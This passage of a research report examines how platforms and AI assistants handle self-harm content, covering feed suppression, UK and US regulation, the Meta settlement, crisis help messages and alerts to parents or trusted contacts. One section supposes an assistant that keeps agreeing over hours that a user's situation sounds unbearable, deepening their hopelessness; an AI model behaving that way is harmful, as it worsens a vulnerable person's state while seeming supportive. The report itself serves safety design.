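Covers are more useful in saved conversations. Someone scrolling through old chats may come across a picture they sent at a very bad time, and seeing it could bring back memories of self-harm. Other people who use the same device might see it too. A plain cover would probably be better than a warning, because the grey panels in the experiment did not make people anxious, even the 47 who guessed that they hid something unpleasant. However, this group was small and had not taken the pictures themselves. The person who sent the picture should be able to uncover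 it, delete it or turn the covers off. This design is a reasonable guess, but it needs testing with people who have self-harmed.

The research on moderators applies most directly when a company's staff review flagged conversations. Reviewers could read the text first, with the picture covered. Das and colleagues mention that Facebook's moderators could sometimes decide from the text alone. If the text is not enough, reviewers should be able to reveal as much of the picture as they need, because a fixed blur might lead them to mistake an old scar for a fresh injury, or the reverse. *HateBuffer* (2025) applies the same idea to words, softening hateful text before moderators read it. That would be risky in a conversation about self-harm, where the person's exact words may be the reviewer's only evidence of whether that person is in danger.

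## Keeping self-harm content out of recommendations

A warning screen covers one picture at a time, so it does little about a feed that shows one bleak post after another, which is how much of the material reached Molly Russell. Recommendation suppression is meant to interrupt that sequence, and Instagram has used it on self-harm content since 2019. It seems to work better in search than in feeds, partly because many of the posts that build up in a feed don't break any rules.

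### How self-harm content builds up

TikTok's For You page and Instagram's Reels consist largely of videos from accounts the user does not follow. The software predicts how likely the user is to watch or react to each candidate video and shows those with the highest scores. It then adjusts its predictions based on what the user does, including how long they spend on a video as well as what they like or share. Someone who stops at a video because it upsets them may get more videos like it.

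Recommendation software can fill a feed with self-harm videos even if the viewer only mildly prefers them. Suppose that 1% of the available videos are about self-harm or despair, and that a teenager watches these for longer than other videos. After each batch, the software doubles the odds of choosing such a video. The table shows what share of the feed these videos would fill with no safeguards, with a filter that blocks 90% of them, and with a rule that no group of similar videos can take up more than a tenth of a batch. All the numbers are invented.

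| Batches watched | No safeguards | Filter that blocks 90% | Limit of one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 5 | 24% | 3% | 10% |
| 10 | 91% | 51% | 10% |
| 14 | 99% | 94% | 10% |

The filter delays the build-up by three or four batches but doesn't prevent it, because the software keeps favouring the videos that the filter missed. The limit prevents the build-up and may not need a classifier trained on self-harm, since the software already has to identify similar videos to recommend more of them.

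Real feeds are less extreme than this because people get bored and platforms mix in other subjects. The limit would also be less reliable in practice, because despair can appear in a poem, a joke or a video about a break-up. If the software put these in different groups, each group could stay under the limit while together they filled the feed.

### How suppression works

The simplest method is for a classifier or moderator to mark a post as ineligible for recommendation. The recommendation software then skips it, but the poster's followers can still see it. A company can tolerate more false flags with this method than with removal, but the poster may not realise the post has been marked, and so may not appeal.

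Platforms can also hide search results. Meta's *Instagram Expands Teen Accounts Inspired by 13+ Content Ratings* (2026) explains that Instagram blocks search terms related to suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. For teenagers, it is extending the block to a wider range of mature subjects and trying to catch misspellings. This stops some searches, but a teenager who never searches can still see the posts in a feed.

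A third method limits repetition. The platform may recommend any one post but space out similar ones, or cap how many a person sees. This suits posts that are harmless or even helpful on their own, such as someone's account of a bad week.

The strictest method hides a post even from people who follow the account. Meta applies this to teenagers, who should not see posts that break its age guidelines in their feed, in Stories or in comments. This affects the poster much more than the other methods do. Most people lose little when strangers don't see their posts, but a 15-year-old's friends are mostly about 15, so this method hides the post from the people most likely to notice that the poster needs help.

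Users can also clear a feed themselves. Fortune (2024) reported that Instagram was testing a button that resets recommendations in Explore, Reels and the main feed. A reset could help someone who has decided to stop looking at self-harm content, but only if they think to use it. Afterwards, the software again bases its recommendations on what they watch.

### From Instagram's 2019 rule to the UK's children's codes

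Instagram's February 2019 rule kept non-graphic self-harm posts out of search results and recommendations for everyone. Later rules focused on children. According to a timeline published by Meta, Instagram began applying new safeguards to under-16s by default in July 2021, with a setting that made sensitive content harder to come across in search, Explore and suggested accounts.

In January 2024 Meta went further and announced that it would stop showing teenagers posts about a person's ongoing struggle with thoughts of self-harm, even if they followed that person. It acknowledged that such posts can reduce stigma, but said they were not necessarily suitable for everyone that young. For teenagers, Meta now put protecting viewers ahead of supporting the people posting, which it had stressed in 2019.

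In the UK, suppressing self-harm content for children became a legal duty on 25 July 2025, when the children's safety duties in the Online Safety Act took effect. The strictest duties require platforms to prevent all children from seeing "primary priority content", which includes posts that encourage, promote or give instructions for suicide or self-harm. Under Ofcom's codes of practice, services with risky recommendation systems should keep this content out of children's feeds.

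Depressive content falls into a weaker category, called non-designated content. The Molly Rose Foundation's *Pervasive-by-design* (August 2025) says Ofcom will require platforms to act on depressive posts they have identified but does not plan to make them look for any. A platform that looks less carefully would therefore have fewer posts to suppress. The foundation also criticises Ofcom's estimate that keeping the most harmful content out of feeds would cost a company about £80,000 upfront. The figure suggests that Ofcom did not expect companies to rebuild their recommendation systems, though a cheap measure could still work.

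### What the feeds recommended

The foundation tested Instagram and TikTok shortly before the UK duties took effect, using accounts registered to a 15-year-old girl. From November 2024 to March 2025, its researchers looked at popular posts under tags associated with suicide, self-harm and depression. This also gave the recommendation software data on the accounts' apparent interests. In May and June 2025, they watched 300 Reels and 342 TikTok videos in the order the software served them.

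They classed a video as harmful if it promoted or glorified suicide or self-harm, or referred to a suicide method. They also included videos that referred to thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or expressed intense hopelessness, in a way that could be harmful in large amounts. The categories in the table overlap. TikTok's figures in the first three rows are shares of the harmful videos, which made up nearly all the videos.

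| Content of recommended videos | Reels, 2023 | Reels, 2025 | TikTok, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoted or glorified suicide or self-harm | 13% | 8% | 8% |
| Referred to a suicide method | 14% | 20% | 16% |
| Referred to thoughts of suicide or self-harm | 55% | 44% | 55% |
| Harmful by the foundation's definition | 99% | 97% | 96% |

Instagram introduced Teen Accounts, which have stricter default settings, between the Molly Rose Foundation's two tests. The foundation believes these accounts changed the kinds of harmful video that Instagram recommended. But the 2023 test covered only 100 Reels, so most of the differences in the table could be due to chance. The safest conclusion is that Teen Accounts did not stop the feed from filling with harmful videos.

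Instagram did better in search, where users could no longer look up any of the tags the foundation had studied in 2023. Under the tags in the new sample, the share of popular posts that promoted or glorified suicide or self-harm fell from 13% to 5%. On TikTok, the share of popular tagged posts that the foundation considered harmful rose from 49% to 66%.

The TikTok results also suggest that the feed was filtering out supportive posts rather than harmful ones. Posts offering peer support or advice on wellbeing appeared regularly under the tags, but the For You page recommended only one in the whole test. Videos that promoted or glorified suicide or self-harm were about three times as common in the feed as under the tags. The foundation chose the two samples differently, so the comparison is rough. Still, if engaging with bleak posts makes supportive ones disappear, a teenager in distress loses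 the part of these communities with the best evidence of benefit.

In the test, harmful recommendations also appeared outside the feed. TikTok displayed suggested searches alongside videos, and some of those searches led to more extreme material. Instagram sent emails recommending harmful posts, much as Pinterest had done to Molly Russell. A company that suppresses a post in one place has to suppress it everywhere else its software makes suggestions.

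Both apps had also started asking users whether they wanted to see more or less of what they were watching. Ofcom's codes call for letting children give negative feedback. The companies added a positive option, and when the researchers chose it for videos about suicide and despair, they were promised more of the same for 30 days. The foundation calls this "gaming" the rules, which may be unfair to the designers because a two-way button is an obvious choice for most subjects. But they should have switched off the positive option for videos on this subject.

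A fifth of the harmful Reels had more than 250,000 likes, which makes the failure harder to excuse. Companies cannot review every upload, but relatively few posts become this popular, so a moderator could check them before the software recommends them to more teenagers.

### Are the tests fair?

Meta disputed the report's claims and its "limited methodology", and pointed to the protections in Teen Accounts. TikTok said the findings did not reflect people's real experience of the app, and that it proactively removed more than 99% of rule-breaking content. That percentage doesn't cover posts that TikTok allows but should not show repeatedly to a 15-year-old.

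The criticism of the method is partly right. The researchers had spent months engaging with posts about suicide and self-harm, so their feeds cannot show what an average 15-year-old sees. The foundation acknowledges this and adds that it did not try to imitate how teenagers use the apps. A real teenager would probably also have watched football, music and friends' videos, so suicide and self-harm posts would have made up a smaller share of the feed.

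But suppression has to work for people who have shown an interest in self-harm. A feed fails the person most at risk if it avoids the subject for everyone else but shows it without limit to a teenager who lingers on it. The test is good evidence that this could happen in mid-2025, but it doesn't measure how often it did.

The other objection is to the word "harmful". On Instagram, the foundation judged 97% of the videos harmful, and the same share expressed intense depression or despair. Many of these videos would be unremarkable on their own, and some may have been disclosures by people who needed support. Newspaper readers who saw only the 97% could easily have imagined a feed of graphic self-harm. Under the narrowest definition, which counts only promotion or glorification, 8% were harmful, or about 24 of the 300 Reels, which is still far too many for an account registered to a child.

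The foundation uses the broader definition because it believes the harm comes from quantity. This is plausible and fits the coroner's findings about Molly Russell's "binge periods". But studies rarely record how many posts people saw, so nobody can say whether a feed where 97% of the videos are of this kind is much worse than one where 30% are.

Amnesty International's *Dragged into the Rabbit Hole* (October 2025) partly answers the first objection because its accounts started fresh. Researchers set up three TikTok accounts as 13-year-olds in France and watched videos about sadness or mental health when the feed offered them. Within about 20 minutes, mental health videos dominated all three feeds. Within 45 minutes, two of the accounts were shown videos expressing suicidal thoughts. The researchers still chose which videos to dwell on, and the sample was very small, but the result suggests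 that a feed can narrow in an evening without months of preparation. TikTok replied that the experiment ignored how real people use the app and that Amnesty had designed it to reach a predetermined result.

### What real teenagers see

Meta has data that outside testers lack. In October 2025 Reuters reported on an internal study in which the company surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year and then examined what Instagram had shown them. Among the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies after using the app, 10.5% of the posts they saw related to eating disorders or body image concerns, compared with 3.3% for the others. The 223 teenagers also saw about twice as much of a wider range of distressing or risky material.

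These were real feeds that nobody had primed for a test. But teenagers who already feel bad may spend longer on such posts, and Meta's researchers said they could not show that Instagram had made anyone feel worse. The study was also more about body image than self-harm. Its most useful finding for suppression is that Meta's existing tools missed 98.5% of the sensitive material the researchers thought might be unsuitable for teenagers. Meta had built those tools to find posts that broke its rules, and most of this material did not break them. Meta said the study showed its commitment to improving its products, and that it had since halved the amount of age-restricted content teenagers saw.

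The Molly Rose Foundation's *Is the Online Safety Act reducing teens' exposure to harmful content?* (2026) reports a survey of 1,825 people aged 13 to 17, which M·E·L Research conducted in UK schools in April and May 2026. In the previous week, 34% had seen high-risk content about suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorders on one of six platforms, compared with 37% in the summer of 2025, just before the Act's duties took effect.

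The foundation concludes that the Act has largely failed to reduce exposure. The survey rules out a dramatic improvement, unless teenagers have become much quicker to notice this content, but it cannot show whether there has been a small one. Chance alone could produce a three-point difference between two surveys of this size, and a different company ran the earlier survey. There is also no way to know what the figure would have been without the Act.

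Depression content again accounts for much of the total. Twenty-six percent of the teenagers had seen high-risk content about depression, 13% about self-harm and 8% about suicide. About 5% had seen posts that encouraged or promoted self-harm. These figures rely on the teenagers' own judgements of what they saw.

For each subject, around three fifths of those who had seen potentially harmful content remembered seeing it in a recommendation feed. About half as many mentioned comments, the next most common place. Teenagers with low wellbeing were nearly four times as likely as those with high wellbeing to have seen high-risk content (57% against 15%). As with Meta's study, the feed may have shown them these posts because they were distressed, the posts may have added to their distress, or they may have been more likely to remember them.

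The survey also found a difference between TikTok and Instagram, which had scored almost the same in the foundation's feed test. Among teenagers who spent between 30 minutes and two hours a day on an app, 30% of TikTok users had seen high-risk content there in the past week, compared with 13% of Instagram users. Perhaps both apps recommend this content once someone shows a strong interest in it, but TikTok starts doing so more easily. Instagram may also have improved in the year between the two studies.

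### The settlement between Meta and the states

American states have sued to change the feeds. A group of attorneys general alleged that Meta had deceived the public about the risks of its apps, built features that led minors to use the apps compulsively, and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. The trial began in Oakland, California, in August 2026. PBS reported that Adam Mosseri testified in defense of the company's record on child safety.

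The two sides filed a proposed settlement on 26 August, during the second week of the trial. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) announced it before the court had approved it. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) recorded Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's approval the day after the filing, and Calvert's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General Over Alleged Harms* (2026) confirms it. Meta will pay about $12.7 billion over ten years, and about $5.3 billion more if YouTube and TikTok adopt some of the same protections and make matching payments. Because the case settled, the court did not decide whether the allegations were true.

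Several of the terms reduce how much teenagers see of everything, including self-harm content. Teenagers in the participating states and territories will have a two-hour daily limit across Instagram and Facebook, which they can turn off only with a parent's permission. They will be able to stop videos from playing automatically, and the apps will prompt them after every 15 minutes of continuous use. However, two hours is still enough time to watch hundreds of short videos.

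Teenagers can also choose a feed without personalised recommendations. It shows posts from accounts they follow, in the order they were posted, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*. Parents who supervise an account can make this feed the default. Hutchinson reported on 2 December that the feed would arrive later that month, and Bell (2026), in *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out*, reported two days later that it was available.

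This feed breaks the loop in which watching one bleak video brings another. It protects teenagers less if they already follow many accounts about self-harm, though Meta's rules should still hide the most worrying posts. It is also optional, so teenagers can still choose the personalised feed. Ofcom's trial of content settings suggests that teenagers may well use the new feed if Instagram offers it at a calm moment. A teenager in the middle of a binge is less likely to look for the setting.

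The settlement's clause on "Sensitive Aggregate Content" deals with accumulation more directly. It limits teenagers' repeated exposure to material that would be acceptable in a single post, including personal accounts of distress, because seeing many such posts can be a problem. For most of the past decade, platforms and regulators have argued instead about which individual posts to allow.

Limiting how often a platform recommends self-harm posts to the same person is a better answer than either side gave at Molly Russell's inquest, where Meta defended such posts one by one. The limit lets people describe their struggles without letting software deliver all of their posts to the same teenager. It also restricts the poster much less than removal does, because other people can still come across the post.

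The clause will be hard to apply. In Meta's own study, its tools missed nearly all of the sensitive material, and Meta can't count posts that its tools don't recognise. It would also need to record how much distressing content each teenager has seen, which is itself sensitive information. No research shows where to set the limit. Meta could help by setting different limits for different groups of teenagers, all below what the feed shows now, and publishing how each group fared.

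Critics doubt that these changes go far enough. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) argues that Meta will still earn nearly all its money from advertising, and so from holding young people's attention. That incentive is real, but a company can be made to act against it if outsiders can check the results. The Molly Rose Foundation wants the UK to ban personalised feeds for under-16s unless a platform prevents harmful recommendations, keeps any one type of content from dominating, and includes a set share of posts from trusted sources. Outsiders could test whether one type of content dominates without judging whether each post is harmful.

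### Accumulation in a conversation

Something similar can happen between a person and an AI assistant. Suppose someone sends a picture of an injury and writes that they feel worthless. The assistant replies kindly, says the feeling makes sense after the day they have had, and asks what happened. A reviewer would probably approve of this. But if the conversation lasts three hours and the assistant agrees 80 times that things sound unbearable, the person may end up more hopeless than when they began. They may also have spent the evening with the assistant when they could have called a friend.

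A safety check that scores each reply separately would miss harm that accumulates over a conversation, just as Meta's tools missed posts that broke no rule. This harm can occur even when the replies don't get worse, so it differs from the problem OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025, that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

Assistants can't easily adopt the remedy platforms use for feeds. A platform can replace the fiftieth sad video in a teenager's feed with one about cooking, and the teenager may not notice. But an assistant that changed the subject while someone was describing their self-harm would be ignoring them. A fixed limit on messages would be worse, since it could cut a person off in the middle of a crisis. Length is also a poor measure of harm, because a long conversation might keep someone from hurting themselves that night.

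Recommendation software has to infer from viewing time whether a video comforted or upset someone, but an assistant can ask. It can mention that the person has been talking about self-harm for a while, and ask whether the conversation is helping and whether anyone else knows. It can also consider the whole conversation, including whether the person has become more hopeless, keeps returning to the same thought, or has started sending pictures of newer injuries. Designers should therefore test whole conversations as well as single replies, and judge them by how the person is doing at the end rather than by how long they stayed.

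## Help messages and alerts to other people

Platforms can also try to get help to the person behind a search or a post, either by showing that person a help message or by alerting somebody else, such as a parent or the police. A mistaken help message does little harm because the person can ignore it, but they cannot undo an alert. AI assistants now use both, and some American states require the help messages.

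### What sets off a help message

The simplest trigger is a search for a term on the company's list. Google has put a box with a helpline number above the results of some suicide-related searches since 2010. On Instagram, people who search for a blocked term see helplines and local organisations instead of posts, according to Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026). Instagram also shows helplines for broader mental health searches, but does not block those searches.

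A friend's report can also trigger a message. Helpline Center's *Reporting Suicidal Comments Made on Social Media* tells worried Americans that a platform's safety team can contact the person who posted, and counsellors on the 988 crisis line can help decide what to do. It recommends calling 911 if someone's life is in immediate danger. After a report on Facebook, the person who posted may see a message saying that a friend is concerned, with options to talk to someone they know, contact a helpline or read advice. A friend may recognise a song lyric or private joke that software would misclassify, but can only report a post they have seen, and Meta hides many posts about self-harm from teenagers.

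Platforms can step in while someone is still writing or broadcasting. In 2017 Facebook began showing on-screen offers of help to people whose live videos had worried a viewer. Doing the same for written posts would mean analysing drafts, which people may reasonably think are private until they post them.

The last trigger is a classifier flag. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) describes how this worked on Koko, a peer-support app whose users were mostly young. Software scored the text of each new post within a fraction of a second, and three moderators judged any post it was unsure about, usually within two minutes. Koko then asked the person who wrote a flagged post what was troubling them and, if the answer was serious, whether they had suicidal thoughts or plans. It listed crisis services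 suited to their country and problem. The person could also reply that the software had made a mistake, an option that other platforms could easily copy.

About 90% of Koko's flags were correct in testing, but the software missed 36% of the posts that human coders considered a crisis. That balance suits an alert to another person better than a help message, because false flags matter less for a help message.

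### How often search engines offer help

In *Abyss or shelter?*, Haim, Arendt and Scherr (2017) tested Google with automated agents that imitated users. Some agents had a history of searches that suggested suicidal intent, some had searched for help, and the rest had searched for unrelated things. Half of them clicked on the top result and half clicked on nothing. Neither the history nor the clicking changed the results of later searches. But Google showed a helpline to some agents from the start and never showed it to the others. A real person who wasn't shown the helpline at first could have searched repeatedly without ever seeing it.

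The help box appeared for 11% of searches worded as requests for help and 25% of searches with potentially harmful wording. Giving priority to people who may be in more danger makes some sense, but most of them were still not offered help, and people already looking for help are probably the most likely to call.

Whether a help message appears can also depend on the user's language. In *How Search Engines Handle Suicide Queries*, Borge, Cosgrove and colleagues (2021) ran ten searches in English and ten Spanish equivalents on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo, with the settings an American user might choose. Hotline information appeared for 53% of the English searches and 13% of the Spanish ones. Across both languages, Google showed it for 55% of searches, Bing for 35% and DuckDuckGo for 10%. With so few searches, one more or one fewer hotline message would shift these percentages noticeably, but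 the gap between the languages is too wide to dismiss. The search engines may have improved since 2021. An assistant could have the same weakness if its makers test its crisis messages mainly in English.

Finding out whether the boxes help is harder. Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019), in *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, used ten months of search records from the United States, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Google showed helpline notices in all four places, but Bing showed them only in the first two, so the researchers could compare people who had searched with and without a notice. They found no significant difference in whether people searched about suicide again. Of those who clicked on a notice, 38.6% searched about suicide again, compared with 40.1% of those who did not click, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

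Cheng and Yom-Tov conclude that the notices do no harm and that any benefit to later searching is small. Search records are a poor way to detect the main benefit, though, because they don't show whether someone called the number. A person might also search again to learn more about getting help. Only the share of ordinary results that discouraged suicide was linked to later searches for suicide prevention (hazard ratio 1.18). This suggests that a search engine should improve the whole page of results and not rely on a box at the top.

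### Whether people use the help

A help message that always appears can still fail if nobody acts on it. Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023) observe in *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* that many platforms show hotlines automatically, but little research has examined whether young people use them.

The Koko trial measured whether people who saw a list of crisis services reported using one. Its 1,580 participants had all written a post that the app classed as a crisis, and all of them saw the list. The app also asked half of them how likely they were to use a service. Only 21.8% of those who later answered the follow-up questions had said "very likely". The app asked the rest of this half what was putting them off and gave a short reply to each concern. Several hours later, 48.9% of this half, including those who had said "very likely", reported using a crisis service, compared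 with 39.8% of those who had seen only the list.

A gain of nine percentage points from a few sentences of text would be valuable, but fewer than half of the participants answered the follow-up questions. If everyone who did not answer had ignored the services, the figures would be 20.5% and 16.1%. The results are also self-reported, and one of the researchers had co-founded Koko. Since both groups saw the list, the trial cannot show how many people would have found a crisis service without it.

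A Dutch trial of the same idea was less successful. Van der Burgt (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, recruited people who had taken a test on a helpline's website, had severe suicidal thoughts and were reluctant to make contact. One group received a message that addressed each person's reason for not calling, with quotations from counsellors and from someone who had sought help. The other group received general advice. Among the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of the first group used a link to the helpline at the end, compared with 35.7% of the second (odds ratio 0.87, 95% confidence interval 0.64 to 1.18). However, people who got the tailored message said they were somewhat more likely to call in future.

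The Dutch result is more reliable in one respect, because the website recorded what people clicked instead of asking them afterwards. It also suggests that a clear choice at the right moment may matter more than persuasive wording. Normally, fewer than 10% of people who take the test go on to the page about contacting the helpline. In the trial, the last screen offered two buttons, one for the helpline and one to exit, and about a third of each group chose the helpline. The comparison is only rough, because the trial's participants had volunteered and stayed to the end.

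Among the reluctant Koko users, 53.1% said they did not seek help because they just wanted to chat, 42.5% because they did not want anyone to call the police, and 30.7% because their thoughts were too intense to share. In the Dutch trial, the most common reason, chosen by 27%, was believing their problems were not serious enough. A standard crisis message could confirm that belief in someone who has shown an assistant an old scar and does not feel they are in a crisis. A person who only wants to chat is already doing so with the assistant, and may be more willing to consider a helpline if the assistant mentions it and keeps talking than if it replaces the conversation with a phone number.

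The value of a help message also depends on who answers. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures for individuals with suicid-related thoughts* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies of telephone and text-based crisis services for adults. People who spoke or wrote to a counsellor were generally less distressed at the end. In the largest study of crisis chats, 45% of users with suicidal thoughts said they felt less suicidal afterwards. Most of these studies compared people before and after a conversation, without a control group, so some might have felt better anyway. An online forum where users supported one another was the exception to the good results, with 35% feeling better and 12% feeling worse. Platforms should therefore be wary of treating a link to a peer forum as equivalent to a helpline.

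Participants in the focus groups that Marchant and colleagues held before the Swansea survey similarly said that some of the services platforms recommend are better than others. Companies rarely test which are better. *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* lists the usual measures of an online campaign as how often people see an advertisement, how often they click on it, and what they do on the page it leads to. These measures don't show whether anyone is safer. Harvard registered a trial on RallyPoint, a social network for American service members and veterans, to see whether brief education would lead more people to reply to posts that software had flagged for distress, but the trial was terminated.

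### From emergency referrals to alerts for parents

Facebook began testing software to find suicidal posts in the United States in 2017, and announced in November that year that it would extend it to most other countries. The software checked the words of a post and the comments below it, since friends asking "Are you OK?" can be a stronger sign than the post itself. Trained staff reviewed the posts it found and could send the person a help message or, if the danger seemed immediate, contact the emergency services. Facebook left out the European Union, where data protection rules are stricter, and people elsewhere could not opt out.

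In an announcement about its AI assistant, Meta (2026) reports that it made more than 19,000 referrals to emergency services around the world in 2025. Meta does not say how many of these people were in danger, how many the police or paramedics found, or what happened to them. The total could include both referrals that saved someone's life and referrals that brought police to the door of a person who had written a bleak joke.

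Meta extended alerts to parents in 2026. Instagram now alerts a parent if their teenager repeatedly tries to search within a short period for phrases that promote suicide or self-harm, phrases that suggest the teenager wants to hurt themselves, or plain terms such as "self-harm". The parent gets a message by email, text or WhatsApp and a notification in the app, with advice on how to talk about it. Meta says it chose a threshold of "a few searches" after studying how people search and consulting experts. It accepts that some alerts will be unnecessary, and that too many would make parents less attentive to them.

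The alerts reached parents in the US, UK, Australia and Canada first and became available worldwide in August. By the end of October they also covered searches on Facebook (Broderick, 2026, *Parents can now get Meta alerts about teens’ suicide, self-harm searches*). They go only to parents who use Meta's supervision tools, which both the parent and the teenager must agree to (APH Networks, *Instagram Will Alert Parents if Teens Repeatedly Search for Self-Harm and Suicide*). So teenagers with the least involved parents are probably the least likely to be covered. Ortutay (2026) notes that Meta announced the alerts while defending itself in two trials. The trials gave Meta a motive to be seen to act, but they aren't evidence of whether the alerts work.

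### Alerts from AI assistants

Both Meta AI and ChatGPT respond to talk of suicide or self-harm with a crisis line, and may also encourage the person to contact someone they trust. More than 75 clinicians reviewed Meta AI's replies to teenagers and suggested improvements. Meta says it is using these suggestions to make sure the assistant acknowledges a teenager's feelings when it gives a helpline and does not end the conversation too abruptly.

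The alerts are newer. OpenAI introduced notifications for parents in September 2025, about a month after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company. In May 2026 it added an option for adults, described in its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). Meta launched parental alerts for Meta AI in July 2026, in the same four countries as its search alerts, and planned to offer them worldwide by the end of the year.

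| Alert | Trigger | Who receives it | What it contains | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram and Facebook searches | Several searches about suicide or self-harm in a short time | Supervising parent | The fact of the repeated searches, with advice | Parent and teenager, through supervision |
| Meta AI | A chat suggesting that a teenager may be at risk, after human review | Supervising parent | A warning, with advice | Parent and teenager, through supervision |
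| ChatGPT parental notifications | Signs of acute distress | Parent with a linked account | A warning | Parent and teenager, by linking accounts |
| ChatGPT Trusted Contact | Talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, after human review | One adult chosen by the user | The general reason for concern, with advice but no transcript | The user and the contact |

Trusted Contact gives the user the most control. When the software detects a possible concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify their contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person first. A small team then reviews the case and aims to finish within an hour. Either the user or the contact can end the arrangement. Its weakness is that the user has to set it up in advance, which people who feel they have nobody to turn to cannot do.

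Meta leans further towards telling someone, and its reviewers notify the parent if a teenager's intention is unclear. Parents can also see the subjects their teenager has raised with Meta AI, including self-harm when the assistant has declined to discuss it, according to Android Central's *Meta gives parents a way to see what their teens are asking*. Fairplay, an American group that campaigns on children's use of technology, objects that this makes parents, rather than the company, responsible for safety. Meta is also building a way to alert emergency services when an adult's or teenager's chat with Meta AI suggests an imminent risk of suicide.

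The search alerts respond only to typed words, so a picture cannot set them off. It is less clear whether a picture can trigger the assistants' alerts. Meta describes a dedicated AI system that looks for conversations in which a teenager refers to hurting themselves, even subtly, and OpenAI describes systems that detect a user talking about self-harm, but neither announcement mentions images. The assistants can interpret photographs, so their makers could include images in these checks. A system that reads only the text would miss a teenager who sends a picture of an injury and writes "this was today". However, a system that reacts to any sign of self-harm in a picture could alert a parent to scars that healed years ago. Both companies should tell users whether a photograph can trigger an alert, so that people know before they decide to send one.

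### What the law requires of chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, was one of the first laws to require help messages from chatbots. It applies to "companion chatbots", meaning AI systems that respond in a human-like way and can meet a person's social needs. The definition depends on what the system can do rather than how the company sells it, so it may well cover general assistants. It excludes tools used only for purposes such as customer service.

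An operator may not let a companion chatbot talk to users without a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis line or text service if they express any of these. The operator must publish the details on its website. From July 2027 it must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referrals it made, and use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

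The number of referrals will be an unreliable measure of safety. A company could raise it by showing the crisis line whenever someone mentions feeling sad, and the number would fall if the software became worse at recognising distress. Every message adds to the number, whether or not the person called. The state would learn more if companies also reported how many people used the link and how often reviewers found that the software had missed a crisis.

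New York's law on AI companions took effect two months earlier, in November 2025. It also requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Neither law requires a company to tell a parent or the police, and neither mentions images. A photograph of a fresh injury could count as expressing self-harm, but a court would have to decide.

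British and European rules are less direct. Under Ofcom's codes, large search engines should show crisis information when people search for suicide, and Ofcom considers that a chatbot which searches several websites can count as a search service. Parliament did not design the Online Safety Act for private conversations with a chatbot, but in February 2026 the government said it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Those duties would apply if a chatbot encouraged serious self-harm, which is a crime in the UK, but they would not in themselves require it to offer a helpline.

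The EU's AI Act bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm, and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. It doesn't require anyone to refer a person in crisis to help, so an assistant could meet both requirements and still respond to a picture of an injury without suggesting any source of help.

### The case for alerts

The main argument for alerts is that someone in danger may not ask for help, and another person can reach them in time. This must sometimes be true, but most of the evidence is about contacting the person at risk, not alerting others. Graupensperger (2025) studied people a mental health company tried to contact within 24 hours of a sign of suicidal thoughts. Those its staff reached were 30% less likely to have such thoughts again, after allowing for how much treatment they had. But people who answer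 a call may already be doing better than people who don't. The researcher's listed affiliation was also Spring Health, a company that provides this kind of care.

People who respond to outreach after a worrying post mostly welcome it. Spahn and colleagues cite work by Keasar and colleagues on volunteers who replied to suicidal posts on an Israeli question-and-answer site. Of 116 responses, about 70% were positive, 16% described something that made it hard to accept help, and 10% were negative. People who resented the message may not have answered. A trained volunteer is also very different from a frightened parent, who may get angry or take away the teenager's phone.

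### Unsafe homes, police and secrecy

An alert can endanger the user if it goes to someone who abuses or controls them. In the Koko trial, 3.2% of the people who agreed that they were in a crisis said that some form of abuse troubled them most. The app did not record who was responsible, and others whose distress came from abuse may have mentioned suicide or self-harm first. If an alert reaches the abuser, a teenager could be punished for telling an assistant about their injuries. The requirement for consent protects teenagers less than it seems to, because one with a controlling parent may not feel able to refuse supervision.

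OpenAI lets adult users choose who is told about a crisis, and warns users before notifying that person. Teenagers need both protections more than adults do. Companies could let them name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, and let reviewers contact that person if the conversation suggests that home is unsafe. This would be difficult to run, and many parents would object to a company withholding this information from them. But reviewers already read the flagged chats, and it is hard to defend a rule that makes them notify a parent regardless of what they have read.

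Police visits carry a different risk. In the United States, officers on some welfare checks have shot the person they were sent to help. More than a third of the people Koko flagged did not say they were in a crisis. About half of these said the software was wrong, and the rest had been writing about someone else. Some of the denials were probably untrue, because about four in ten of those who said the software was wrong and answered the follow-up questions had gone on to use a crisis service. But police sent after every flag would still have visited many people who were safe. When danger is rare, most flags can be wrong, as the example of rare self-harm images showed.

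Assistants could follow the more careful practice of crisis lines, which typically contact emergency services only when someone's life is in immediate danger and the counsellor could not agree with them on a less intrusive plan. Koko told its users that fewer than 1% of calls to lifelines lead to a visit from emergency services. Many people who injure themselves do not want to die, so a self-harm image alone rarely shows that someone's life is in danger and should seldom be enough for a referral to the police.

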